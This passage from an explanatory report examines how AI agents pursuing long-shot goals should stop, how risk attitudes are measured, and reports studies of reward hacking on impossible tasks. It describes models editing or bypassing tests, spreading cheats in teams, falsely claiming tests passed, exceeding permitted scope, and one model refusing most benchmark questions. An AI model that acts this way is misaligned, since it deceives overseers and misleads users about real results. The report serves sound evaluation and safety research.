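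A claimed solution that the verifier can't confirm should score no higher than an honest failure. Otherwise the agent has a reason to present its failures as possible solutions. But an honest failure should also score well below a confirmed solution. If a confirmed solution scores 1 and an honest failure scores 0.9, an attempt with a 2% chance of success raises the expected score by only 0.002, so even a small penalty for computing time would make the agent give up immediately.

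### Writing a stopping clause

A stopping clause should contain a budget, a review point, a required report and a statement of how failure will be scored. For the running example, it might read:

> Make at most 103 attempts, at no more than $300 each, and return any money you don't use. Keep enough of each attempt's budget to check the proof and write it in Lean. After 50 failures, or earlier if you think the problem is out of reach, stop and send me a report. List the approaches you tried, why each one failed, anything you proved, what you spent, and your estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. Continue only if I approve. An accurate report of failure will score at least as well as a solution that the verifier can't confirm, and better than a false claim.

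After 50 failures, another attempt is still worth about $2,000 if the original assumptions are right, so the reviewer will often let the agent continue. The review is mainly for checking those assumptions. If all 50 attempts used the same flawed idea, they are strong evidence against that idea but weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. Before approving more than the original budget, the reviewer should also ask for a specific result, such as a verified lemma, because the agent may always believe it is close.

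A good report also saves other agents from repeating the work. If ten agents attempt a problem none of them can solve and don't share their failures, each will make 103 attempts, and the laboratory will spend $309,000 instead of $30,900.

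## Measuring how an agent treats small chances

A decision rule or a stopping clause is useful only if the agent follows it. Counting the agent's successes is a poor way to check this when success is unlikely. An agent that fails all 300 of its test runs may still have a success rate of 1%, because the probability of 300 straight failures at that rate is 0.99^300, or about 5%. More generally, after n runs without a success, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

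For example, Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark has 68 problems. If we treat them as a random sample of similar problems, solving none is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.3%. GPT-6 Astra solved two, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.4% to 10%. The official scores alone therefore don't establish that Astra is better at such problems than any one of the four models that solved none.

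Comparing two agents takes even more runs. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs of each agent is then about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two success rates. The table applies this to agents of which one succeeds twice as often as the other.

| Success rates | Runs of each agent | Cost of both at $300 a run |
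|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 79 | $47,000 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | $684,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | $14 million |
| 1 and 2 in a million | 23.5 million | $14 billion |

The formula applies only if the runs are independent. A tester who makes 1,140 runs on one open problem learns how often the agent solves that problem, but perhaps very little about how often it solves other problems.

### Judging choices instead of results

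Results are also a misleading measure of whether an agent chose well. Suppose an agent makes 34 attempts at the prize and price in the running example, each with a 2% chance of success. For a user who wants to maximise expected value, all 34 choices are right. But the agent has about an even chance of failing every time and losing $10,200, in which case an agent that declined every attempt would look better.

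A tester should therefore judge each choice by the information the agent had when it made it. One way is to calculate the expected value the choice gave up. Declining an attempt with a 2% chance of success gives up $9,700, and making one with a 0.02% chance gives up $200. Luck doesn't affect these scores. The tester also needs far fewer runs, because every run contains a choice but very few contain a success. By the formula above, 36 runs of each agent are enough to distinguish one that makes the attempt half the time from one that makes it 80% of the time. The tester can also stop each run as soon as the agent has chosen, which saves most of the $300.

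The method requires the tester to know the chances the agent faced, as in a simulated task where the tester sets them. Nobody knows the chances for a real open problem, so the tester can only compare the choice with the agent's own estimate and check that estimate separately. The tester can use the two checks to learn whether to fix the agent's estimates or its decision rule.

### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer runs

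Sometimes a tester needs to know how often an agent does something rare, such as solving a very hard problem or breaking a constraint. Simply counting occurrences is impractical if the behavior happens only once in a million runs, but several methods can reduce the number of runs needed.

If the behaviour has stages, the tester can measure each stage separately. Suppose an agent notices a flaw in its verifier, then writes a program to exploit it, then breaks in. If each of these three steps happens 1% of the time given the previous ones, the whole sequence happens once in a million runs. The tester can save the agent's state whenever it passes a stage and start new runs from there. A thousand runs at each stage should show about ten cases of the next step, so 3,000 partial runs give an estimate typically within a factor of two. The saved states must be typical of how agents reach that stage,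 and the method misses any route to the same behaviour that skips the stages.

Another approach is to run more tests on the kinds of request where the behaviour is common, then correct for the oversampling. If 1 in 10,000 requests offers an enormous prize, and the agent acts recklessly on 1% of those, a thousand tests on such requests will show about ten reckless acts. Dividing the 1% by 10,000 gives the overall rate. This approach also misses reckless acts on kinds of request that the tester didn't think of.

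In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues described a method for extrapolating from ordinary tests. For each query, they estimated the probability of an unwanted response instead of waiting for one to occur. The largest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so they could forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. These forecasts are reliable only if the pattern continues beyond the test. The method is also easier to apply to a single response than to an agent that works for 16 hours, because the probability of a long series of actions is much harder to estimate.

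### The certainty-equivalent method

To measure an agent's attitude to risk, a tester can find its certainty equivalent for one gamble. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) do this in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They offer a model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure number of tokens, which ranges from 5 to 15. The tokens have no value outside the game. The model faces each of these eleven choices 50 times.

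The researchers then fit a curve to the answers, in which the chance of taking a sure amount x is

1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)).

The certainty equivalent, −a/b, is the sure amount at which this chance is 50%. For example, suppose the gamble has an expected value of 10 tokens, and a model takes 7 sure tokens instead 20% of the time, 8 tokens 50% of the time and 9 tokens 80% of the time. Its certainty equivalent is 8 tokens, so it gives up two tokens, or 20% of the expected value, to avoid the risk.

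A risk-neutral model doesn't always score exactly 10, because the gamble and 10 sure tokens have the same expected value and it could choose either. If it takes the gamble at 9 and the sure amount at 10, the curve crosses 50% at about 9.5. If it takes the gamble at 10 as well, the curve crosses at about 10.5. Any score in that range is compatible with risk neutrality.

A low certainty equivalent is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the agent dislikes risk or that it has little use for more of the prize. Mikaelson and colleagues don't try to separate these explanations. The measured preferences can also depend on how the agent is asked. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, asked the small model Gemma-2-9B to state its certainty equivalents for gambles over $0, $50 and $100, and separately had it make 3,000 choices between pairs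 of such gambles. The two methods implied clearly different preferences.

For a long shot, the tester also has to space the sure amounts differently. Even spacing works for a coin toss, but for a 2% chance of $500,000, steps of 5% of the prize start at $25,000. That is more than the gamble's expected value of $10,000, so even a fairly risk-seeking agent might take the sure amount every time. Multiplying the sure amount by a fixed factor at each step works better.

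### The Rethink Priorities benchmark

The benchmark's main comparison covers nine models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the wording of the gamble, the size of the stakes, who receives the prize and whether the tokens have consequences. They also wrote 13 realistic scenarios on topics such as medicine, pensions and an AI system's access to tools.

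Newer models mostly came closer to maximising expected value. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. The newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more often in every family except GLM.

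Better arithmetic doesn't explain most of this change. When the older models chose the option with the lower expected value, most of them had usually calculated the expected values correctly but based their choice on details of the scenario instead. Newer models more often ignore the scenario. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Ignoring the scenario makes the newer models easier to predict, but it is a drawback if the scenario contains a legal limit or a harm that the stated payoffs leave out.

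The agreement with expected value weakened as the stakes rose. In one test, the models compared sure amounts with a coin toss that paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which the prompt stated. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the expected value was $10, but at $10 million it gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the toss. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% at $10 and 24% at $10 million, so it would have accepted about $7.6 million instead of a toss between $5 million and $15 million. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. A developer who uses small sums to test a model that is more sensitive to stakes will therefore underestimate its caution with large ones.

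Five of the nine models also chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when it played for itself and 7.76 when it played for a human. The prompt asked it to estimate the human's preferences, so the extra caution may reflect a belief that people dislike risk. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was 9.50 in every case. A user who wants a long shot should probably say so, since some models seem to assume that users don't.

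### The exceptions among Claude models

Claude Opus 5 was the most risk-averse of the leading models and the most sensitive to context. It gave up more than 20% of the expected value in six of the 13 scenarios. In one of them, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10. In the quoted example, Opus 5 chose the 14. It wrote that the gamble offered 45 on average, but that it shouldn't try to maximise its own autonomy.

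The certainty-equivalent method assumes that the agent wants more of whatever the gamble offers, but Opus 5 denied wanting more autonomy. An agent with no wish for autonomy could turn down the gamble whatever its attitude to risk, so calling Opus 5's choice risk-averse is misleading. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated autonomy as a quantity to increase and followed the expected values, which a developer may find more worrying.

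Opus 5 was also less consistent than the other three models in a stability test that used up to 37 rewordings of the token gamble and 31 versions with an extra sentence. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens when the prompt stayed the same, compared with at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. It moved by 1.459 tokens depending on whether the model saw the eleven choices together or separately. Higher figures mean less stability, but the paper's wording is inconsistent on this point, and one passage describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four.

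Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of the comparison because it refused so many questions. In some of the games it played for itself, it refused every question, even when the tokens had no consequences. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the prompt described the sure option first. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the same questions. The paper describes the refusals as extreme risk aversion in one place, but their dependence on the order of the options suggests that Opus 5.5 was reacting to the prompt, so its attitude to risk remains unmeasured.

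The benchmark's main limitation for long-shot goals is that every gamble has even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend further tests with very low probabilities of extreme results. One agent might give up anything for a tiny chance of a large enough prize, while another ignores every chance below 1 in a million. Both would make the same choices at even odds and modest stakes, so both could score close to expected value on this benchmark.

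### Tests with small probabilities

The St Petersburg game, which has infinite expected value, is a closer test of how an agent treats small chances. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. Each model answered with a number, 10 times at a setting that makes its answers nearly fixed and 30 times at a more random setting. The median bid was $20 at the nearly fixed setting and $10 at the more random one. Only two or three models gave an infinite bid.

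The models did not keep to these low bids, which look like ordinary human caution, when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses. The limit reduced the game's expected value to $21, and 25 or 26 of the 28 models bid that amount. The shorter game can never pay more than the original and sometimes pays much less, so no sensible attitude to risk could justify a higher bid for it. Yet at the random setting at least 11 models must have bid more for the shorter game, since at least half of those with finite bids offered $10 or less for the original.

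In another version, a model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price, so it could afford at most $100 a game. About half the models bid the full $100. A player who did this would lose money more than 98% of the time, and would need a very rare prize of thousands of dollars to come out ahead. The researchers also gave the models a sum of money for a single game, and classed 13 of the 28 as bidding close to all of it. These choices fit an agent that maximises expected value without limit.

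These results show that a low bid in the standard game is poor evidence of a stable limit on small chances. They don't prove that the models are fanatics, because the models mostly answered without extended reasoning and may have picked the most prominent number in the prompt. Huang and colleagues caution that their experiments can't identify the cause. Telling the models to imagine being human left 73 of the 112 patterns unchanged at the fixed setting.

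*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller gamble. Models chose between a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 and a sure $5, and between a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $5. People tend to gamble in the first case and take the sure loss in the second, much as they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The four main models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, never gave this pair of answers in 100 tries each.

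The result suggests that these models don't share the human tendency to give small chances too much weight. But the score combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how often a model took the long shot. The gamble and the sure $5 also have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral model could choose either. All the models in the study date from 2022 to 2024. Telling them to act as rational investors who maximise expected utility raised the share of rational answers by only about four percentage points on this and two related questions.

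*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a distortion opposite to the human one. Five AI models and 120 people guessed whether a coin was in a red or a blue box, knowing how many of the ten boxes were red, and bet part of their points on the guess. A statistical model fitted to the choices suggested that the AI models treated likely events as even more likely and unlikely ones as even less likely, and did so more strongly than people. The AI models nearly always chose the more common colour, which is the right answer even at 6 to 4, so they may not have misjudged the odds. The smallest chance in the task was 10%, so the result is weak evidence about chances of 0.1%.

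### Whether stated choices predict actions

All these experiments ask models to choose between described options. An agent with a research budget faces the same kind of choice in the middle of a long task, where nobody has listed the probabilities or pointed out that it is a gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what agents do, and cite studies in which models' stated preferences were only weakly related to their behaviour as agents. They leave testing whether their risk profiles predict reward hacking or breaches of safety rules to future work. Another reason to doubt the answers is that models can sometimes recognise an artificial test.

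Barkan and colleagues came closer to real decisions by offering models paid programming work, but half the tasks were solvable. None of these studies links a model's stated attitude to small chances with what it does as an agent pursuing an unlikely goal, so a developer shouldn't treat a good score on such questions as evidence of safe or sensible behaviour.

### A proposed test set

The following test set is a proposal that nobody has validated. It offers a 10% chance of $1,000, a 0.1% chance of $100,000 and a 1 in a million chance of $100 million, so the expected value is always $100. The table shows the certainty equivalents that several decision rules predict, with a coin toss for comparison. The last row uses the probability-weighting curve that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992, but values money in proportion to its amount.

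| Rule | 50% chance of $200 | 10% chance of $1,000 | 0.1% chance of $100,000 | 1 in a million chance of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Bounded utility, half its ceiling at $10 million | $100 | $100 | $99 | $9 |
| Cut-off at 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | $50 | $10 | 10 cents | a hundredth of a cent |
| Human probability weighting | $84 | $186 | about $1,400 | about $22,000 |

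On the coin toss, the first three rules give the same answer and the last looks slightly cautious. At 1 in a million, their answers differ widely. An agent with human probability weighting would pay about 220 times the expected value, although a test at even odds would have classed it as mildly risk-averse.

The tester should present each gamble in a measured and a claimed version. In the measured version, the agent can inspect the program that draws the winning number, or a long record of earlier draws. In the claimed version, a stranger sends a message stating the same chance and prize without evidence. An agent that reasons well should usually pay less for the claimed version. The tester can then make the claimed prize a thousand times larger. If the agent's certainty equivalent rises in proportion, a Pascal's mugger could exploit the agent.

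The tester should also run one version in which the prize goes to the user and another in which it goes to an account the agent controls. In the user's version, the prompt should state the user's attitude to risk, so the tester can check whether the agent follows it. The right answer for the agent's own account depends on the developer's specification. A developer who wants the agent to be cautious with its own resources but risk-neutral with the user's should find a low certainty equivalent for the agent's account and one of about $100 for the user.

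Three probabilities, two sources of evidence and two recipients make 12 questions. The sure amounts could run from 3 cents to $3 million, each ten times the last, which avoids a tie at exactly $100. Asking each question 50 times at each of the nine amounts takes 5,400 short answers. The tester should put each option first in half of the trials, use several wordings and report refusals separately. Once the tester knows roughly where the agent switches, testing smaller steps around that point will give a more accurate figure.

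Testers should then build the same choices into working tasks. For example, the agent could have a budget and a tool that buys attempts at a simulated problem, and could learn the odds only from a log of earlier attempts. The tester would vary the price of an attempt and record when the agent stops buying. The tester should also record the agent's estimate of the odds, so that a misreading of the log isn't mistaken for an attitude to risk. If the prices at which agents stop buying match their stated certainty equivalents, developers can use the quicker questions for routine checks. Otherwise, they should rely on the tasks.

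## Testing what an agent does when honest success is out of reach

An agent with a long-shot goal will usually run out of honest ideas before it succeeds. It can then report failure or try to get the verifier to accept a false solution. Trying to pass off a false solution is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing what was intended. Testers can find out which an agent tends to do by giving it a task that has no honest solution.

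### Why harder goals favour false successes

Suppose an agent knows a trick that gets a false solution past the verifier 90% of the time. On a problem it can solve honestly half the time, using the trick instead raises its chance of passing by 40 percentage points. The gain is 88 points if the chance of honest success is 2%, and 90 points if the problem is impossible. An agent that cares only about passing therefore has almost the same reason to cheat when honest success is very unlikely as when it is impossible.

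Hard problems also give the agent more time to find a trick, because it keeps working when its honest attempts fail. The earlier calculation of false successes assumed that wrong solutions pass at a fixed rate, but an agent that searches for faults in its verifier can raise that rate. On ordinary tasks, where most passes are honest, a tester might hardly notice the same tendency to cheat.

People want persistent agents for long shots, but persistence also gives agents more opportunities to cheat or exceed their permitted scope. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they met an obstacle. A new long-running model, which had disproved an old conjecture of Erdős, often kept trying, including outside its permitted scope. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models compromised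 the AI company Hugging Face's systems during internal security evaluations in July 2026, and Redwood Research found that the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

### ImpossibleBench

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that any reported success on an impossible task must come from an unintended shortcut. The tester therefore only has to count successes, whereas in ordinary tests someone has to read the agent's work to tell a hack from a solution.

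*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) turned two existing sets of programming tasks into impossible ones, on which an honest agent scores 0%. Each task has a written description of what the program should do and a set of tests that check the program. In one version, a language model changed the expected answer of a single test, so that a correct program fails. In the other, it added a test that contradicts an existing one, so that no ordinary program can pass both. The agent could read and edit the tests but was instructed not to change them.

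These results are for models from 2025. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible software repairs with one changed answer. On those with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. The models cheated much less on short programming puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed answer.

Small changes to the instructions greatly changed how often the models cheated. On contradictory puzzles, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under loose instructions. When told to stop at a flawed test and explain the flaw, it cheated 1% of the time. The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions told the models to pass all the tests, so the models that cheated were partly obeying a contradictory order. But both models also cheated more than 85% of the time under instructions that didn't include those words.

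Letting models end a repair task by asking for human help also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Allowing repeated submissions raised the cheating rate on contradictory repairs from 33% to 38% on average, while the share of ordinary repairs that the models solved rose from 80% to 83%. Agents with long-shot goals usually need many attempts, so their designers have to accept some added risk of cheating or remove the opportunity to cheat.

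Zhong and colleagues also asked other models to read the transcripts and flag the cheats. These monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on puzzles but only 42–65% on repairs, partly because some agents gave plausible reasons for doing what the faulty test required.

### Newer models that stop or ask for help

Single agents cheated less in later tests. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven contradictory repair tasks from ImpossibleBench. The table shows how often each model escalated the problem to a human without other cues, such as news of what another agent had done.

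| Instructions and tools | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wording, limited tools | 6 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| Strict wording, open tools | 7 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| ImpossibleBench wording, limited tools | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

No model edited the tests in any of these 46 episodes. The strict wording put the tests out of scope but included no instruction for handling a contradiction, and Fable always escalated. The ImpossibleBench wording included an instruction to stop if the agent found flawed tests, and Fable shifted to stopping without escalating. Both responses are honest, but a user who wants to hear about a faulty task should ask for a report and name the person who should get it.

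The samples are too small to show that these models never cheat. Fable made no edits in 20 episodes, Sol none in 16 and Gemini none in 10, so true rates of up to about 14%, 17% and 26% respectively remain plausible. The test was also easier than ImpossibleBench in one respect, because the prompt told the agents that the tests contradicted each other and that no change to the program could satisfy them, which nobody can tell an agent working on an open problem.

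### Agents that see one another's work

A model that behaves well alone may cheat in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on programming puzzles with a faulty test. Preregistration means that he fixed the design and the analysis in advance. The instructions forbade the agents to work around the tests and told them to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which gave these results:

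| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from one sentence about acceptance. In a separate comparison, single agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Specifications for long-shot goals often define success as a solution that the verifier accepts. A developer should test an agent with that exact wording, since the agent may assume that anything the verifier accepts is allowed.

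Seeing teammates fail honestly can also encourage agents to cheat. After seeing six teammates' honest code fail, 14% of agents cheated, while none did in equally small teams with an empty record. Sharing failures helps agents avoid repeating work, as described in the section on stopping, but a laboratory that uses such a record should check that it doesn't also encourage cheating.

Warnings worked best before the verifier had accepted a cheat. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, compared with 12 after one honest agent's warning and 2 after two warnings. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Because a single wrong acceptance can do so much damage, the laboratory should keep results out of the shared record until it has checked them independently.

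The effect depends heavily on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though that result is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

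### Shortcuts on tasks with an honest solution

An agent given an impossible task can only cheat or fail, but an agent given a long shot can also keep working honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on small machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut. Each agent had to make predictions that scored well on a public test set, and the researchers then checked the predictions on hidden data where the shortcut didn't work.

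In one task, for example, many samples shared a source, such as a user or device. An agent could learn a general pattern that also worked for new sources, or it could predict each sample from its source's average, which worked only for sources it had already seen. In another task, the public test set contained near-copies of the training examples. A third task had random labels, so no honest method could do better than chance.

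Two judge models classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. In half the runs, the prompt warned the agents against such shortcuts, which lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, with a drop of 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it didn't help. For six of the seven agents, another judge found signs in at least 88% of the hacking runs that the agent recognised the shortcut, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

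The figure for runs without a warning is weaker evidence of cheating than the 54.0% for agents that had been warned. The unwarned agents were told to get the best public score and not to use the test answers, but they weren't forbidden to predict from a source's average in the training data. Many human analysts would consider that a sensible method if they expected the same sources to appear again. The agents tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced.

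The judges found hacking in 82.5% of runs on the task with shared sources, 72.5% on the one with near-copies, and only 16.3% on the one with random labels. These results seem to contradict the idea that agents cheat more when honest success is impossible, but the three tasks differ in more than difficulty. On the first two, the shortcut used data the agent was allowed to use, while on the third, the shortcut required fitting the public answers in some way. The judges also didn't count reading those answers as hacking if the final program made no use of them, and they disagreed most often on the random-label task.

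### Whether difficulty itself leads to cheating

A better comparison keeps the task and the shortcut the same and varies only the difficulty. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. They planted a bug and a solution file in each game, and software recorded when an agent used either one. For most of the five models and three games, the hack rate rose steadily as difficulty increased over five levels. Explicitly banning hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, so the trend is more reliable than any single rate.

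ImpossibleBench found the opposite pattern, with models cheating more on the impossible versions of easy repairs than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents need time to understand a complicated program even if they only want to cheat. The two results are compatible if cheating depends on how hard the honest solution is compared with the shortcut. In the games, the honest solution became harder while the planted file stayed as easy to open. In the repairs, a more complicated program may have made both the honest solution and the shortcut harder. If this explanation is right, low-probability goals are most dangerous when they are hard to reach honestly and the verifier is weak.

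Repeated failure may matter as well as difficulty. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal sign of repeated failure in three open models. They had each model write stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, then calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two kinds. The resulting measure rose as they told the model about more failed attempts, up to about ten.

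In the ten turns before Qwen3.6-27B hacked, the measure rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the model's total activity. In honest runs, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. But an alarm set at the level where runs turned to hacking would also go off in 73% of the honest runs. The pattern was different in GPT-OSS-20B, where the measure was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated.

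The researchers also reduced the activity they had measured. On one impossible repair, a moderate reduction lowered Qwen's cheating rate from 97% to 39%, and the model kept trying honest fixes for longer. A larger reduction brought the rate to 0%, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed, which a tester who counted only hacks would miss.

### Testing a specification on matched tasks

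These results suggest testing a specification on easy, hard and impossible versions of the same task. The effort an agent makes may reasonably differ between versions, but its honesty and its respect for limits should not. The following design is a proposal that nobody has validated:

| Version | Acceptable result | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, solved in most runs | A solution | Shortcuts used |
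| Hard, solved in about 2% of runs | A solution or an honest report of failure | Shortcuts used, false claims of success, false claims that the task is impossible |
| Impossible | A report of what is wrong, or of failure | Any pass, and any run without an honest report |

Every version should have the same instructions, tools, budget and planted shortcut. For a mathematical task, the tester could start with a theorem that has a known proof, supply hints for the easy version, and make the statement false for the impossible version by changing a number. For a task that uses tools, the tester could remove a tool that every successful run needed, as Cheng and colleagues did.

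The hard version is necessary because an agent that calls every task impossible would score perfectly on the impossible version. On a real open problem, the agent usually can't know whether a solution exists. If it finds none, it should say so and estimate the chance that more work would help, as the stopping clause requires.

Testers should record an agent's actions as well as its final result to check whether it stays in scope. An agent can edit a protected file, get a pass and then restore the file, leaving no trace in the finished work. The test should make out-of-scope actions possible, since otherwise it can't show whether the agent would avoid them. But everything within reach should be a harmless copy, because the agent may attack whatever it can find.

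The test should also resemble the real job. If the agent will work for three days beside fifty others, a one-hour test of a single agent will miss much of what could go wrong. The tester should include a shared record of failures and, in some runs, a planted cheat marked as accepted. Developers should repeat the test after further training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that training one small model on programming tasks that rewarded hacking raised its hack rate on impossible puzzles from 3% to 38%.

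A large difference in hack rate between versions is fairly easy to detect. By the formula in the previous section, distinguishing a rate of 5% on the hard version from 15% on the impossible one takes about 140 runs of each. Showing that an agent hacks rarely enough for a low-probability goal takes far more runs. If honest attempts succeed 2% of the time and 90% of the passes should be real, the hack rate must be below about 0.22%. To be 95% confident that it is, a tester would need about 1,350 runs without a single hack, which would cost $405,000 at $300 a run. At a 0.1% success rate, the test would take 27,000 runs and cost about $8 million. For goals that unlikely, developers can't rely on test results alone, so they also need constraints that keep the verifier out of the agent's reach and an independent check of every success it claims.
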